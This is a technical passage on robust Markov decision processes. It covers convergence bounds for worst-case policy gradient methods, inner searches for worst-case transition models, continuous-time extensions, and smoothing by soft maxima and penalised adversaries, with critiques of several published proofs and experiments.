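Let ℓ be the smoothness constant of the returns, L a bound on the norm of their gradients, and α the step size. Take λ = 1/(2ℓ), so that the proximal point π̂_t minimises Φ(y) + ℓ‖y − π_t‖² over policies y. The envelope gradient at π_t has norm 2ℓr, where r = ‖π_t − π̂_t‖.

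*Compare with the old proximal point.* The envelope at π_{t+1} is a minimum over all policies, and π̂_t is one of them, so

Φ_λ(π_{t+1}) ≤ Φ(π̂_t) + ℓ‖π_{t+1} − π̂_t‖².

*Remove the projection.* Since π̂_t is already a policy, projection leaves it where it is, and so

‖π_{t+1} − π̂_t‖² ≤ ‖π_t − αg_t − π̂_t‖² ≤ r² − 2α⟨g_t, π_t − π̂_t⟩ + α²L².

Because Φ(π̂_t) + ℓr² is the envelope at π_t, the two inequalities combine to

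Φ_λ(π_{t+1}) ≤ Φ_λ(π_t) − 2ℓα⟨g_t, π_t − π̂_t⟩ + ℓα²L².

The step makes progress if the inner product is large enough, that is, if −g_t points towards the proximal point.

*Use the tolerance.* The return under P_t can't exceed Φ, and it is ℓ-weakly convex, so

Φ(π̂_t) ≥ J_{P_t}(π̂_t) ≥ J_{P_t}(π_t) − ⟨g_t, π_t − π̂_t⟩ − (ℓ/2)r².

By the choice of P_t, J_{P_t}(π_t) is at least Φ(π_t) − ε_t. Rearranging gives

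⟨g_t, π_t − π̂_t⟩ ≥ Φ(π_t) − Φ(π̂_t) − ε_t − (ℓ/2)r².

*Use the proximal point once more.* The function Φ(y) + ℓ‖y − π_t‖² remains convex after we subtract (ℓ/2)‖y‖². Its value at y = π_t is therefore at least (ℓ/2)r² above its minimum, which means that

Φ(π_t) ≥ Φ(π̂_t) + ℓr² + (ℓ/2)r².

So the inner product is at least ℓr² − ε_t. In terms of the envelope gradient, ℓr² equals ‖∇Φ_λ(π_t)‖²/(4ℓ), and the result for one step is

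Φ_λ(π_{t+1}) ≤ Φ_λ(π_t) − (α/2)‖∇Φ_λ(π_t)‖² + 2ℓαε_t + ℓα²L².

Now add up these inequalities over all T steps. The envelope can fall in total by at most Δ, the gap between its starting value and its minimum. Dividing by αT/2 leaves

average of ‖∇Φ_λ(π_t)‖² ≤ 2Δ/(αT) + 4ℓε̄ + 2ℓαL²,

where ε̄ is the average tolerance. At least one iterate does no worse than the average, so some policy in the run is near-stationary once the right-hand side is small. ∎

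The argument uses neither rectangularity nor a finite list of models. Wang and colleagues also claim that such a policy is nearly optimal, which is false in general.

The analysis uses the smoothness of J_{P_t} because P_t may not be a true worst-case model. If it is one, g_t is a subgradient of Φ, and the analysis needs only the weak-convexity constant of Φ, which can be far smaller than the smoothness constant of J_{P_t}.

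### What the bound says about running time

The first term of the bound falls as α grows and the last one rises. They are equal at the step size of Davis and Drusvyatskiy, α = √(Δ/(ℓL²T)), where the bound becomes

4L√(ℓΔ/T) + 4ℓε̄.

With exact worst-case models, the squared gradient therefore falls as T^(−1/2) and the gradient as T^(−1/4), so reducing the gradient tenfold takes 10,000 times as many steps.

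The constants are enormous. Kitamura and colleagues use a step size of 1/√T and bound the smallest envelope gradient in the run by

T^(−1/4) √(4/(1−γ) + 4A²/(1−γ)⁷).

For two actions and γ = 0.9, the sum under the root is 40 + 160,000,000, so guaranteeing an envelope gradient of at most 1 takes about 2.6×10¹⁶ steps. In the two-state example, no policy has an envelope gradient above 2.1 in these coordinates, so a run of that length guarantees only a gradient of about half the largest possible value.

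Much of the excess comes from the step size. The terms 40 and 160,000,000 are far out of balance, so steps of 1/√T are much too long for constants of this size. With the balanced step size above and Δ = 10, the largest possible gap, the same guarantee takes 16ℓL²Δ, or about 1.2×10¹⁰ steps. Wang and colleagues add another large factor by bounding the gap by 2ℓS. In the two-state example, this bound is 14,400, while Δ is at most 0.82.

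Even with the right constants, the bound is pessimistic. With p as the variable, ℓ = 9.74, L = 2.98 and exact worst-case models, the bound requires about 18,000 steps to guarantee an envelope gradient of 0.5, which in this example means a policy within 0.026 of p = 1/2. The balanced step size for such a run is 0.0007. The slope of Φ has size at least 0.9, so every step moves p by at least 0.00065, and the run reaches the kink from any starting point in fewer than 800 steps.

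The bound is useful for showing how the error scales with T and ε, and for proving that the method must eventually pass near a stationary policy. It is almost no help in deciding how long to run a program.

### Choosing the step size

If T is fixed in advance, the step size can be α = c/√T throughout. Otherwise it can be α_t = c/√(t+1), which worsens the bound only by a factor of order log T. The theoretical constants are too loose to set c, so c has to be chosen through trial runs. A reasonable first guess is a value at which the first step changes the largest action probability by about 0.1. One can then try values a factor of three apart and compare the worst-case returns after equal computing time.

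The right c depends on the units of the costs. Multiplying all costs by 10 multiplies the gradients by 10, so c must be divided by 10 to keep the policy on the same path. The tolerances must also be multiplied by 10.

The proof needs little change when gradients are sampled. If the estimate of ∇J_{P_t}(π_t) is unbiased, the one-step inequality holds in expectation, with L² replaced by a bound on the estimate's expected squared norm. Noise in the estimated returns, however, can make the program choose the wrong model. If every estimated return is accurate to within δ, the chosen model's return may be up to 2δ above the worst model's. This error belongs in ε_t, and averaging more gradient samples afterwards doesn't remove it.

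### How small the tolerance must be

If the tolerance ε is fixed, the bound on the squared norm of the envelope's gradient keeps a term of 4ℓε however long the run. With ℓ = 3,600 and ε = 0.0001, this term is 1.44, so the bound on the norm itself never falls below 1.2.

This isn't just a loose proof. Consider two functions of one variable,

J₁(x) = −(ℓ/2)x² and J₂(x) = ε − √(2ℓε) x.

Their difference J₂ − J₁ is the square of √ε − √(ℓ/2) x, so the maximum of the two is always J₂, a straight line with slope −√(2ℓε). At x = 0, J₁ is exactly ε below the maximum and has zero slope. A search with tolerance ε may return J₁ every time, and then the method never leaves x = 0, even though the maximum decreases as x increases. The envelope gradient stays at √(2ℓε), which is 0.85 for the numbers above and only a factor of √2 below the bound.

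Many problems are easier than this. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the search in the two-state example can return the wrong model only when p is within 0.00002 of 1/2. The envelope gradient there is at most 0.17, even at λ = 1/7,200, the value corresponding to ℓ = 3,600.

In the worst case, though, the tolerance has to shrink with the square of the desired envelope gradient, e. To keep the second term below e²/2, the average tolerance must be at most e²/(8ℓ), which is 0.00000035 for e = 0.1 and ℓ = 3,600. Return estimates from simulations can't get near this precision. If the return of a single trajectory has a standard deviation of 3, even a tolerance of 0.0001 takes about 3.6 billion trajectories per model.

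Wang and colleagues shrink the tolerance geometrically, so the tolerances add up to at most ε₀/(1−γ) and their average falls like 1/T. They allow ε₀ to be as large as √T. For T = 10,000 and γ = 0.9, the starting tolerance can be 100, while no return can exceed 10. Any model in the set is therefore good enough for the first 22 steps, which makes sense because a precise worst case is unnecessary while the policy is still rough.

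Later the schedule becomes stricter than necessary. After about 350 steps at γ = 0.9, the tolerance has shrunk by a factor of 10¹⁶, which is about the limit of double-precision arithmetic. For the bound, the average tolerance only has to fall as fast as the other terms, like 1/√T, and ε_t = ε₀/√(t+1) achieves that. Which schedule is better depends on the inner solver. If the solver's error shrinks by a factor γ per sweep, it needs just one more sweep each time the tolerance shrinks by γ, so the geometric schedule takes little computation until it reaches machine precision. But with a solver that takes on the order of 1/ε² steps, the hundredth policy update under that schedule would take about a billion times as many steps as the first.

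### Which policy to return

The proof shows that some iterate is near-stationary but doesn't identify it. Computing the envelope gradient at every iterate would take far too much computation. One option is to pick an iterate at random, since the bound on the average squared gradient then holds in expectation for the chosen iterate. With probability at least 1/2, the squared gradient there is at most twice the bound.

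DRPG instead outputs the policy with the lowest worst-case return Φ. This is usually the better choice, because the user wants a low Φ and near-stationarity is only a means to it. The near-stationary iterate is one of the candidates, so the output policy's Φ is at least as low, even if its envelope gradient is large.

This rule can select a poor policy when the early tolerances are loose, because the recorded cost of π_t is J_{P_t}(π_t), which may be as much as ε_t below Φ(π_t). Suppose the run on the two-state example starts at p = 0.9 and the first search, with a tolerance of 5, returns P₁. The recorded cost is then 4.74. Since Φ is at least 8.18 everywhere, no later policy with an accurate search can beat this, and the program outputs p = 0.9, whose true worst-case return is 8.90. Wang and colleagues' pseudocode has a related problem. Read literally, it compares all the policies under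 the same model, which would favour whichever policy suits that model.

The remedy is to save a few dozen policies from the run, evaluate each at the end to the same small tolerance, and return the best. This takes little computation compared with the run itself, and it gives an accurate estimate of the worst-case return, which the training log does not provide.

### Finding the worst model in a rectangular set

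For a finite list of models, the error of the inner loop is negligible. For an s-rectangular set, the natural method is robust value iteration with the policy held fixed, which repeats the update

v(s) ← max over P(·|s,·) in 𝒫_s of Σ_a π(a|s) [c(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)].

If the sweeps start from v = 0, the error after n sweeps is at most γⁿ/(1−γ), so 110 sweeps are enough to bring it below 0.0001 when γ = 0.9.

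DRPG needs a model as well as a value, and the models that attain the maxima in the last sweep provide one. A model chosen using a slightly wrong v could in principle have a noticeably lower return than v, but this cannot happen if the sweeps start from v = 0 and the costs are never negative. In that case v never decreases from one sweep to the next, and the return under the last model is at least as high as the latest v. The sweeps can then stop as soon as γ/(1−γ) times the largest change in the last sweep is at most ε, because the model's return is within ε of the worst case.

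Starting each search from the previous policy's v saves sweeps, but a sweep may then lower v in some states. Subtracting a constant from every entry of the starting v restores the guarantee. The constant is the largest drop that one sweep would cause in any state, divided by 1−γ.

Every sweep requires solving an optimisation problem for each state. Wang and colleagues note that for common sets these problems are convex programs with about S variables, which become linear programs when the set limits the sum of the absolute changes (the L₁ norm) or the largest one (the L_∞ norm). Often a formula replaces the program. Suppose the estimated next-state probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the values of the three states, which the agent wants to keep low, are 2, 5 and 10, and the adversary may change the probabilities by a total of 0.2 in the L₁ norm. The adversary does best by moving 0.1 of probability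 from the state with the lowest value to the one with the highest, which raises the expected value from 4.5 to 5.3. If the lowest-value state has a probability below 0.1, the adversary takes the rest from the state with the next lowest value.

For a ball of radius β in the Euclidean norm, the largest increase is β times the norm of the values after subtracting their mean, provided no probability becomes negative. In the example, β = 0.1 gives an increase of 0.57. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Derman and colleagues, 2023) derives such formulas for all L_p balls. With these formulas, computing a robust gradient takes about as much computation as an ordinary one, so there is little reason to use anything else for sets of this kind.

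Wang and colleagues also propose projected gradient ascent on the model. The derivative of the return with respect to a transition probability is

∂J_P(π)/∂P(s′|s,a) = d(s) π(a|s) [c(s,a) + γV(s′)] / (1−γ),

so the ascent moves probability towards expensive next states, most strongly after the states and actions that the policy uses most. After each step the program projects the model back onto 𝒫, which is a convex problem if 𝒫 is convex.

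The return isn't concave in P, but for a convex s-rectangular set the ascent still can't get stuck at a bad model. The argument is similar to the one for policies in an ordinary MDP. The gain from moving to a worst-case model P⋆ is a sum of one-state gains, weighted by how often the policy visits each state under P⋆. At every state, the best available one-state change gains at least as much as the change to P⋆ does there, and never less than zero. Because μ has full support, the policy also visits each of these states under the current model, so any positive gain is reflected in the gradient. Rectangularity guarantees that the best changes at all the states combine into a model in 𝒫, a step that fails if the states are linked.

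The ascent needs on the order of 1/ε² steps, with a step size of (1−γ)³/(2γS²). For two states, two actions, γ = 0.9, equally likely starting states and ε = 0.01, the theorem asks for more than 10¹³ steps, while robust value iteration takes 66 sweeps. The real gap is surely smaller, since this bound is as loose as the others, but on a small table the ascent has no obvious advantage. (Anyone who copies the pseudocode should note that it returns the model with the lowest cost among those visited. The adversary wants the highest.)

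Its advantage is that it extends to models with few parameters. A full table has S²A transition probabilities. Wang and colleagues replace it by

P(s′|s,a) ∝ P̄(s′|s,a) exp(θ·φ(s′)/λ_sa),

where P̄ is the estimated kernel, φ(s′) is a short list of features of the next state, and the adversary chooses θ and the positive numbers λ_sa. This form comes from sa-rectangular sets that limit the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P̄, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. There the worst-case kernel has exactly this shape with the value function in place of θ·φ. With 8 states, 3 actions and two features, the adversary has 26 parameters instead of 192 probabilities. But the same θ acts in every state, so the set is no longer rectangular and the guarantee for the ascent is lost.

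### When the adversary's choices are linked

For general non-rectangular sets, finding the worst model is NP-hard. Kitamura and colleagues recall that even approximating its return is.

Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, use Langevin sampling. It is gradient ascent on the model with random noise added to each step:

P ← projection onto 𝒫 of P + η∇J_P(π) + √(2η/β) × Gaussian noise.

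The noise lets the search leave a local maximum. After a long time, the models it visits approximately follow a distribution proportional to exp(βJ_P(π)), which concentrates near the worst case when β is large. But a larger β also makes the search move between local maxima less often. The method eventually finds the global worst case, but it may take exponentially long. Given the hardness result, no method can be fast on every such problem unless P = NP.

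They also give a faster deterministic method whose remaining error grows with a measure of how far the set is from rectangular. This error enters the convergence bound as a tolerance that the user can't reduce. With ℓ = 3,600, an error of 0.1 leaves a bound of 38 on the envelope gradient, which is too large to be a useful guarantee, although the policy may still be good.

| Method | Uncertainty sets | Work for an error of ε | Certain to come within ε of the worst? |
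|---|---|---|---|
| Solve every model | finite lists | one linear system per model | yes |
| Robust value iteration | s-rectangular | order log(1/ε) sweeps | yes |
| Projected gradient ascent | convex and s-rectangular | order 1/ε² steps | yes |
| Langevin sampling | convex, possibly linked | may be exponential | only with high probability, in long runs |
| Deterministic method of Li, Kuhn and Sutter | convex, possibly linked | moderate | no, unless the set is nearly rectangular |

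For linked sets, running the ascent from several starting models is a safeguard that takes little compute. If the runs end at different returns, the highest is a lower bound on Φ(π), and the spread gives some idea of how unreliable a single run would have been. The error may be larger than the spread, since all the runs may have missed the worst model.

### DRPG's experiments

Wang and colleagues tested DRPG on Garnet problems, which are randomly generated MDPs with a given number of states, actions and possible next states. They used three problem sizes with sa-rectangular sets, where each state-action pair could lead to a fifth of the states, and two with s-rectangular sets, where each pair could lead to any state. For each setting, they ran DRPG for 200 iterations on 50 random instances and compared its cost with the optimal robust cost from robust value iteration. The difference fell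 to nearly zero, as did its 5th and 95th percentiles.

The Garnet results are good evidence that the code works and that the theoretical step counts are far too pessimistic. They are weaker evidence for the method, because dynamic programming already solves every one of these problems and was used to compute the optimal cost for comparison. The case for gradient methods depends on uncertainty sets that link different states, which none of the Garnet problems had. Random instances may also contain few bad stationary policies, so success on 50 of them doesn't show that such policies are rare in problems people care about.

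The plots show the error |J_{P_t}(π_t) − J⋆|, where J⋆ is the optimal robust cost. With a loose tolerance, J_{P_t}(π_t) can be close to J⋆ by chance while Φ(π_t) is well above it. This matters only in the early iterations if the tolerance shrinks as the algorithm prescribes. The plots also show error by iteration rather than by running time, and each iteration includes a complete search for a worst-case model, so they don't show whether DRPG was faster than value iteration.

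The second experiment, an inventory problem with 8 states, 3 actions and γ = 0.95, is closer to the intended use. The adversary controls the parameters θ and λ_sa of the exponential form above. For both step sizes tested, DRPG reached a much lower worst-case cost than a policy gradient method that ignored the uncertainty, but any method that takes the worst case into account ought to do so. The set isn't rectangular either, so a gradient search for the worst model may miss it, and the true worst-case costs could be higher than those reported. Although the problem is described as one of holding costs, the experiment draws the cost of each transition at random between 0 and 1, so it tests the optimiser more than inventory control.

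A more informative test would use a few simulators that differ in several states. On small instances, searching over a fine grid of policies would give the true optimum without dynamic programming.

### Continuous time

Many control problems have no natural time step. Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda (2026), in *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes*, extend the double loop to systems whose state x follows a differential equation

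dx/dt = f̄(t, x, u) + g_ξ(t, x, u).

Here u is the action, f̄ is the estimated dynamics, and g_ξ is a disturbance whose parameters ξ the adversary chooses from a compact set. The cost accumulates over a fixed period without discounting and may include a final cost that depends on the system's final state. The policy has parameters θ, and the objective is again the worst cost over all ξ. The researchers also treat systems with random noise.

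The gradient with respect to ξ can be computed in two ways. The pathwise method runs forwards in time and tracks how the state changes with each parameter. The adjoint method runs backwards and computes a vector w_t, the rate at which the remaining cost changes with the state at time t. The gradient is then the integral of w_t · ∂f/∂ξ over the period, where f is the right-hand side of the equation for the state. The adjoint method needs only one backward pass, even if ξ contains the weights of a neural network. With either method, a simulation with time step h has an error proportional to h.

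The derivation of the adjoint formula for the adversary holds the actions fixed while the dynamics change, but a policy that observes the state will react to the change. For example, suppose the system dx/dt = u + ξ starts at x = 0 with the policy u = −x, and the only cost is the value of x at time 5. The true derivative of the cost with respect to ξ is 1 − e⁻⁵, or about 0.99. With the equation for w_t as printed, the adjoint formula gives 5 because it ignores how the policy corrects for the disturbance. The pathwise formula includes this reaction and gives the right answer. An implementation of the adjoint method should add the policy's response to the equation for w_t.

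Veeravalli and colleagues claim much faster convergence than T^(−1/4). In their main theorem the distance from the optimal worst-case cost shrinks by a constant factor at every policy update, so an error of ε takes only on the order of log(1/ε) updates. The theorem assumes a good deal:

- The dynamics, costs and policy are smooth, with bounded derivatives.
- For every fixed model, half the squared gradient of the cost is at least a constant μ times the distance from that model's optimum. This is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, a stronger relative of gradient dominance.
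- A similar condition holds for the adversary, with the projected gradient in place of the gradient.
- The visits to each state don't change too much from one worst-case model to the next.
- The policy's step sizes stay above some positive number.

To derive the adversary's condition for a full table of transition probabilities, the researchers also assume that the projected gradient is always at least a fixed fraction of the size of the unprojected one. This excludes the most common situation in robust optimisation, where the worst model is on the boundary of the set and the cost would rise further beyond it, because the projected gradient is then zero but the unprojected one isn't. They suggest keeping the model slightly inside the boundary, or using parameters that can't leave the set.

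The proof has a larger gap. It shows that changing the model multiplies the cost of any policy by at most some factor M, then applies the same factor to the policy's *excess* cost over the best policy for that model, which doesn't follow. In the two-state example with p limited to the range from 0.1 to 0.9, the policy p = 0.9 is the best one for P₁, so its excess cost under P₁ is zero. Under P₂ its cost is 8.90 and the best possible is 4.74, so its excess cost is 4.16, which is more than M times zero for any M.

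Repairing that step wouldn't be enough, because the argument bounds the distance from the robust optimum by the policy's excess cost under its own worst-case model. That excess stays at 8.18 for a compromise such as p = 1/2. The step-size condition points to the same problem, since steps that stay above a fixed size keep jumping across a kink. The fast rate might hold where the objective has no kinks, but the proof doesn't establish it for worst-case problems in general.

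A second algorithm in the same paper optimises a probability distribution over policies against a distribution over models. It represents each distribution by N samples and moves the samples by Langevin steps. The convergence theorem covers the exact distributions. For finite N, the researchers state the result only conditionally, because they have not proved that the samples stay close to the distributions throughout the run.

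This algorithm also has a different goal. In the two-state example, ignoring the algorithm's regularisation, the best distribution gives probability 1/2 each to p = 0 and p = 1 if the adversary must choose before the policy is drawn. Its expected cost is 4.5 under either model. But as single policies, p = 0 and p = 1 are the two worst available, each with a worst-case return of 9. A user who deploys one sample from the final distribution may therefore get a policy with a very poor worst-case return. To benefit from the distribution, the user would have to draw a new policy for every episode and be sure that the adversary can't respond to the draw.

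In the experiments, the nominal system is linear with a quadratic cost, and the disturbance is a small neural network with bounded weights. Veeravalli and colleagues report that the continuous-time gradients clearly outperform robust policy gradient methods designed for discrete time. This result supports using the gradient formulas on such systems, but it isn't evidence for or against the fast rate.

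## Smoothing with soft maxima, regularised adversaries and proximal terms

Plain subgradient steps keep jumping across a kink unless the step size shrinks. Alternatively, changing the problem to remove the kink allows ordinary gradient descent with a constant step size. The drawback is bias, since the best policy for the changed problem may not be the best for Φ.

### The soft maximum

Suppose the uncertainty set is a list of m models, and write J_i for the return under the i-th. The soft maximum replaces Φ by

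S_σ(π) = (1/σ) log Σ_i exp(σJ_i(π)),

where a larger σ gives a closer fit. The sum is at least its largest term and at most m times that term, so

Φ(π) ≤ S_σ(π) ≤ Φ(π) + log(m)/σ.

A policy that minimises S_σ therefore has a worst-case return within log(m)/σ of the best possible. The gradient is a weighted average,

∇S_σ(π) = Σ_i w_i ∇J_i(π), with w_i = exp(σJ_i(π)) / Σ_j exp(σJ_j(π)).

Each update computes the weights, steps against the weighted average of the models' gradients and projects the resulting policy onto the set of valid policies. If one model is clearly the worst, it gets nearly all the weight, and the step is almost the usual subgradient step. Near a tie, the tied models share the weight and their opposing slopes cancel.

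The drawback of smoothing is the curvature it adds. Along a line of policies, the second derivative of S_σ is the weighted average of the returns' second derivatives, plus σ times the weighted variance of their slopes. At p = 1/2 in the two-state example, both returns have second derivative −9.74 and their slopes are ±2.98, with variance 8.85, so the curvature of S_σ is 8.85σ − 9.74.

| σ | Largest error, log(2)/σ | Curvature at p = 1/2 | Minimisers of S_σ |
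|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | −0.9 | 0.28 and 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.069 | 78.8 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 875 | 0.50 |

At σ = 10, gradient descent is stable for step sizes below 2/78.8, or about 0.025. With a step size of 0.01, it goes from p = 0.4 to 0.497 in five steps and then settles at 1/2. Plain subgradient descent with the same step size keeps oscillating between 0.470 and 0.530.

At σ = 1 the smoothing is too strong. The best policy becomes a local *maximum* of S_σ, and gradient descent settles near p = 0.28 or 0.72, where the worst-case return is 8.67 instead of 8.18.

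Smoothing favours policies that suit a simulator with many near-copies in the list, another bias that the example's symmetry hides. If the list contains P₁ twice, Φ doesn't change, but S_σ counts P₁ twice and its minimiser at σ = 10 moves to p = 0.513, where Φ is 0.04 above its minimum. Grouping the copies and dividing one simulator's weight among them fixes this.

At σ = 100, the exponentials of returns around 8 overflow double precision, so an implementation should subtract the largest return before exponentiating. The weights also amplify noise in the return estimates. An error of 0.1 in the difference between two returns changes the ratio of their weights by a factor of 2.7 at σ = 10 and by a factor of 22,000 at σ = 100.

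### How large to make σ

Deng and Gao give a general theory of smoothing for weakly convex functions, with the soft maximum as one example. They show that if the gradient of the smoothed function is close to zero, a nearly stationary point of the original function lies nearby. Both the distance to that point and the size of its subgradient contain a term of order √(1/σ). To bring both below ε, σ must be of order 1/ε².

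This cancels the expected gain, because gradient descent on a function with curvature σ takes about σ/ε² steps to find a gradient of size ε. For this σ, that is 1/ε⁴, the same as for subgradient steps. Deng and Gao reduce the rate to 1/ε³ by using the fact that only the upward curvature of S_σ grows with σ. The bound on its downward curvature depends only on the returns, so adding a fixed quadratic term makes the problem convex. They solve this convex problem with an accelerated gradient method, move the centre of the quadratic to the solution, and repeat. Each solve takes a number of steps proportional to the square root of the curvature, about 1/ε, and the centre has to move about 1/ε² times. In their experiments on robust nonlinear regression, smoothing converged more steadily than subgradient methods and performed better.

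The rule σ ∝ 1/ε² is as conservative as the other bounds in this field. Even with the two-state example's own constant of 9.74, guaranteeing a subgradient of at most 0.1 requires σ to be about 5,400, although σ = 10 already gives the exact minimiser.

One can reduce the amount of smoothing during the run instead of fixing it. *Variable Smoothing for Weakly Convex Problems with Non-Euclidean Directions* (Najar, 2026) analyses this for the Moreau envelope. At step k, the envelope parameter is proportional to k^(−q) and the step length to k^(−p), with 0 < q < p < 1. The smallest smoothed gradient so far then falls at least as fast as k^(max(p−1, q−p)). The rate for stationarity in the original problem is also limited by k^(−q), under a condition on the problem's linear part. If the smoothing shrinks too fast, the objective becomes badly conditioned before the iterates have made progress, and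 if it shrinks too slowly, the bias dominates.

Najar highlights p = 7/12 and q = 1/3, which give k^(−1/4) for both measures. The same formula allows better choices, such as p = 0.66 and q = 0.33, which give k^(−0.33) for both. This is close to the k^(−1/3) that Najar obtains by holding the parameters constant within each stage and restarting.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to policies, because each step would need an exact proximal point of Φ, but the soft maximum has the same trade-off. A simple schedule is to run with a fixed σ until progress stalls, then double σ, halve the step size and continue from the current policy. One can choose the first σ so that log(m)/σ is about a tenth of the spread between the models' returns. At p = 0.4 in the two-state example, this gives σ = 11.

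### Smoothing for contamination sets

With infinitely many models, a sum over models is no longer available. Wang and Zou found a way around this for contamination sets, where the adversary controls the next state with probability R and the nominal kernel P̄ applies otherwise. The worst-case values satisfy

V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [c(s,a) + γ(1−R) Σ_s′ P̄(s′|s,a) V(s′)] + γR max_s′ V(s′).

They replace the last maximum by (1/σ) log Σ_s′ exp(σV(s′)), so the sum runs over states instead of models.

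This formula works better here than an average of the values with weights proportional to exp(σV), also called a softmax. Raising one state's value by δ can change that average by more than δ, or lower it, so repeated Bellman updates may not converge. The logarithmic formula has non-negative derivatives that sum to one, so the updates shrink errors by a factor γ.

Each Bellman update adds an error of at most γR log(S)/σ, where S is the number of states, and these errors add up to at most γR log(S)/((1−γ)σ) over all future steps. With 12 states, R = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and σ = 1, the bound is 2.24, where the return is never more than 10.

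Wang and Zou prove that about 1/ε³ gradient steps bring the worst-case return within 3ε of the optimum. Keeping the smoothing bias to order ε requires σ of order 1/ε. The curvature grows with σ, so gradient descent takes about σ/ε² steps, which gives the 1/ε³ rate. Here ε measures the shortfall from the optimal worst-case return, so the rate isn't directly comparable with the 1/ε⁴ for the envelope gradient. When the program has to estimate everything from samples of the nominal kernel, their bound becomes 1/ε⁷, so each extra decimal place of accuracy takes ten million times as many samples.

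They tested several values of σ on a Garnet problem with 12 states and 6 actions. Performance was poor at σ = 1 and approached that of the unsmoothed algorithm as σ increased. Smoothing therefore gave a provable convergence rate but did not produce better policies. Their other experiments compared robust with non-robust training on Garnet problems and on Taxi, a small driving task. Robust training had better worst-case performance whenever R was positive.

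### Why these sets need no robust algorithm

The ordinary MDP to which Wang and colleagues reduced the contamination problem has the discount factor γ(1−R) and the same optimal policies. To see why, let U(s) be the policy's expected cost under P̄ with that smaller discount factor. The term γR max V in the equation above is the same in every state, so it raises all values equally. Solving for the constant gives

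V(s) = U(s) + (γR/(1−γ)) max_s′ U(s′).

An ordinary MDP has a policy that minimises U in every state, and this policy also minimises V. With γ = 0.9 and R = 0.1, the planner can use a discount factor of 0.81, which shortens the effective horizon from 10 steps to about 5. A policy gradient with that discount factor would have been the natural baseline for Wang and Zou's experiments.

*Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for problems with a fail state. It also warns that the smaller discount factor should be used only in the training objective, while tests and any limits on a policy's costs should keep the original γ.

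So this form of robustness amounts to caring less about the distant future, which may not be what the planner wanted. The reduction doesn't extend to similar-looking sets. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021), which used contamination sets before Wang and Zou's gradient method, shows that they lie inside the total-variation ball of radius R, where the adversary may move up to R of the probability in any way. (The paper calls the ball less conservative, but a larger set can only make the worst case worse.)

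For sa-rectangular sets, kinks are less harmful than the two-state example suggests. Let Q(s,a) be the worst-case action value. A projected step against the gradient moves probability towards actions with lower Q, so the new policy satisfies Σ_a π′(a|s) Q(s,a) ≤ V(s) in every state. The left-hand side is one robust Bellman update for π′, starting from V. Since this update doesn't raise any entry, later updates don't either, and they converge to the worst-case values of π′. A step of any size therefore never raises the worst-case return, provided that the chosen model is exactly the worst in every state. The argument fails in the two-state example because the set links the two actions in s₀, and changing the policy there changes which model is worst.

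### Charging the adversary

The soft maximum has a second reading. It equals the largest value of

Σ_i w_i J_i(π) − (1/σ) Σ_i w_i log w_i

over all weights w that sum to one. In other words, an adversary mixes the returns and receives a bonus for spreading the weight. The same idea works for kernels, if we charge the adversary D(P) for moving away from a nominal model:

Φ_D(π) = max over P in 𝒫 of [J_P(π) − D(P)].

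By Danskin's theorem, the gradient of Φ_D at π is ∇J_P(π) whenever P is the only maximiser. If D is nonnegative, Φ_D never exceeds Φ, and the gap between them is at most the largest possible penalty.

For example, take all mixtures of P₁ and P₂ in the two-state example, with weight (1+m)/2 on P₁, and charge the adversary (c/2)m². Near p = 1/2 the return is about 8.18 − 2.98m(p − 1/2). The adversary's best choice is m = −2.98(p − 1/2)/c, and the penalised worst case is about

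8.18 + 8.85(p − 1/2)²/(2c).

With c = 0.1, the kink becomes a parabola with curvature 88.5, and the bias is at most 0.05, much like the soft maximum with σ = 10.

A penalty doesn't always make the worst-case model unique. If the adversary can choose only P₁ or P₂, both incur the same penalty and the kink remains. On a general convex set, the return isn't concave in P, and a penalty of (c/2)‖P − P̄‖² guarantees uniqueness only if c exceeds the return's smoothness constant in P. The general bound puts this constant at 7,200 for two states at γ = 0.9. With c that large, moving from the even mixture to P₁ adds a penalty of 3,600, when no return exceeds 10. The adversary would hardly move from the nominal model, so the planner would again be relying on that model.

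Charging separately at every step avoids this difficulty. Let the adversary pay 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) from P̄ at each transition. The worst-case values then satisfy

V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [c(s,a) + (γ/β) log Σ_s′ P̄(s′|s,a) exp(βV(s′))],

and the worst-case model is proportional to P̄(s′|s,a) exp(βV(s′)). It is unique for every positive β, because each one-step problem is linear in the probabilities minus a strictly convex charge. The policy gradient keeps its usual form, d(s)Q(s,a)/(1−γ), with d and Q computed under the worst-case model and the charges included in Q.

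This is a softer problem than the original, and increasing β doesn't recover Φ. In the earlier example with next-state values 2, 5 and 10 and a nominal expected value of 4.5, the penalised value is 5.0 at β = 0.1 and 7.1 at β = 0.5. It tends to 10 as β grows, because the adversary can then move to the worst reachable state with almost no penalty. Approximating Φ itself requires keeping the uncertainty set as well and using only a small penalty.

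Zhang, Hu and Li (2024) prove in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* that such penalised problems are equivalent to planning with a risk-averse criterion. The logarithmic term above is the entropic risk measure, which for small β is roughly the mean of the next state's value plus β/2 times its variance. A planner who fully trusts P̄ but dislikes variation would therefore choose the same policy as one who faces the penalised adversary. The equivalence holds for every convex risk measure, each with its own penalty. A hard uncertainty set corresponds to a penalty of zero inside the set and infinity outside, and the matching risk measure may not be differentiable everywhere.

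The penalised problem's guarantee weakens as the true kernel's divergence from P̄ grows. If that divergence is at most k for every state and action, the policy's true cost is at most the penalised value plus γk/(β(1−γ)), which is 0.9 for k = 0.01, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The planner needn't fix k in advance, which helps when there is no natural uncertainty set.

Zhang and colleagues prove that projected gradient with a constant step size comes within ε of the optimum in about 1/ε² steps. Their theorem includes hard sa-rectangular sets, which is plausible because steps on those sets never raise the worst-case return. But the theorem assumes exact gradients. The gradient is an expectation over trajectories from the worst-case model, while the data usually come from the nominal model, and Zhang and colleagues consider the gradient very hard to estimate from such data.

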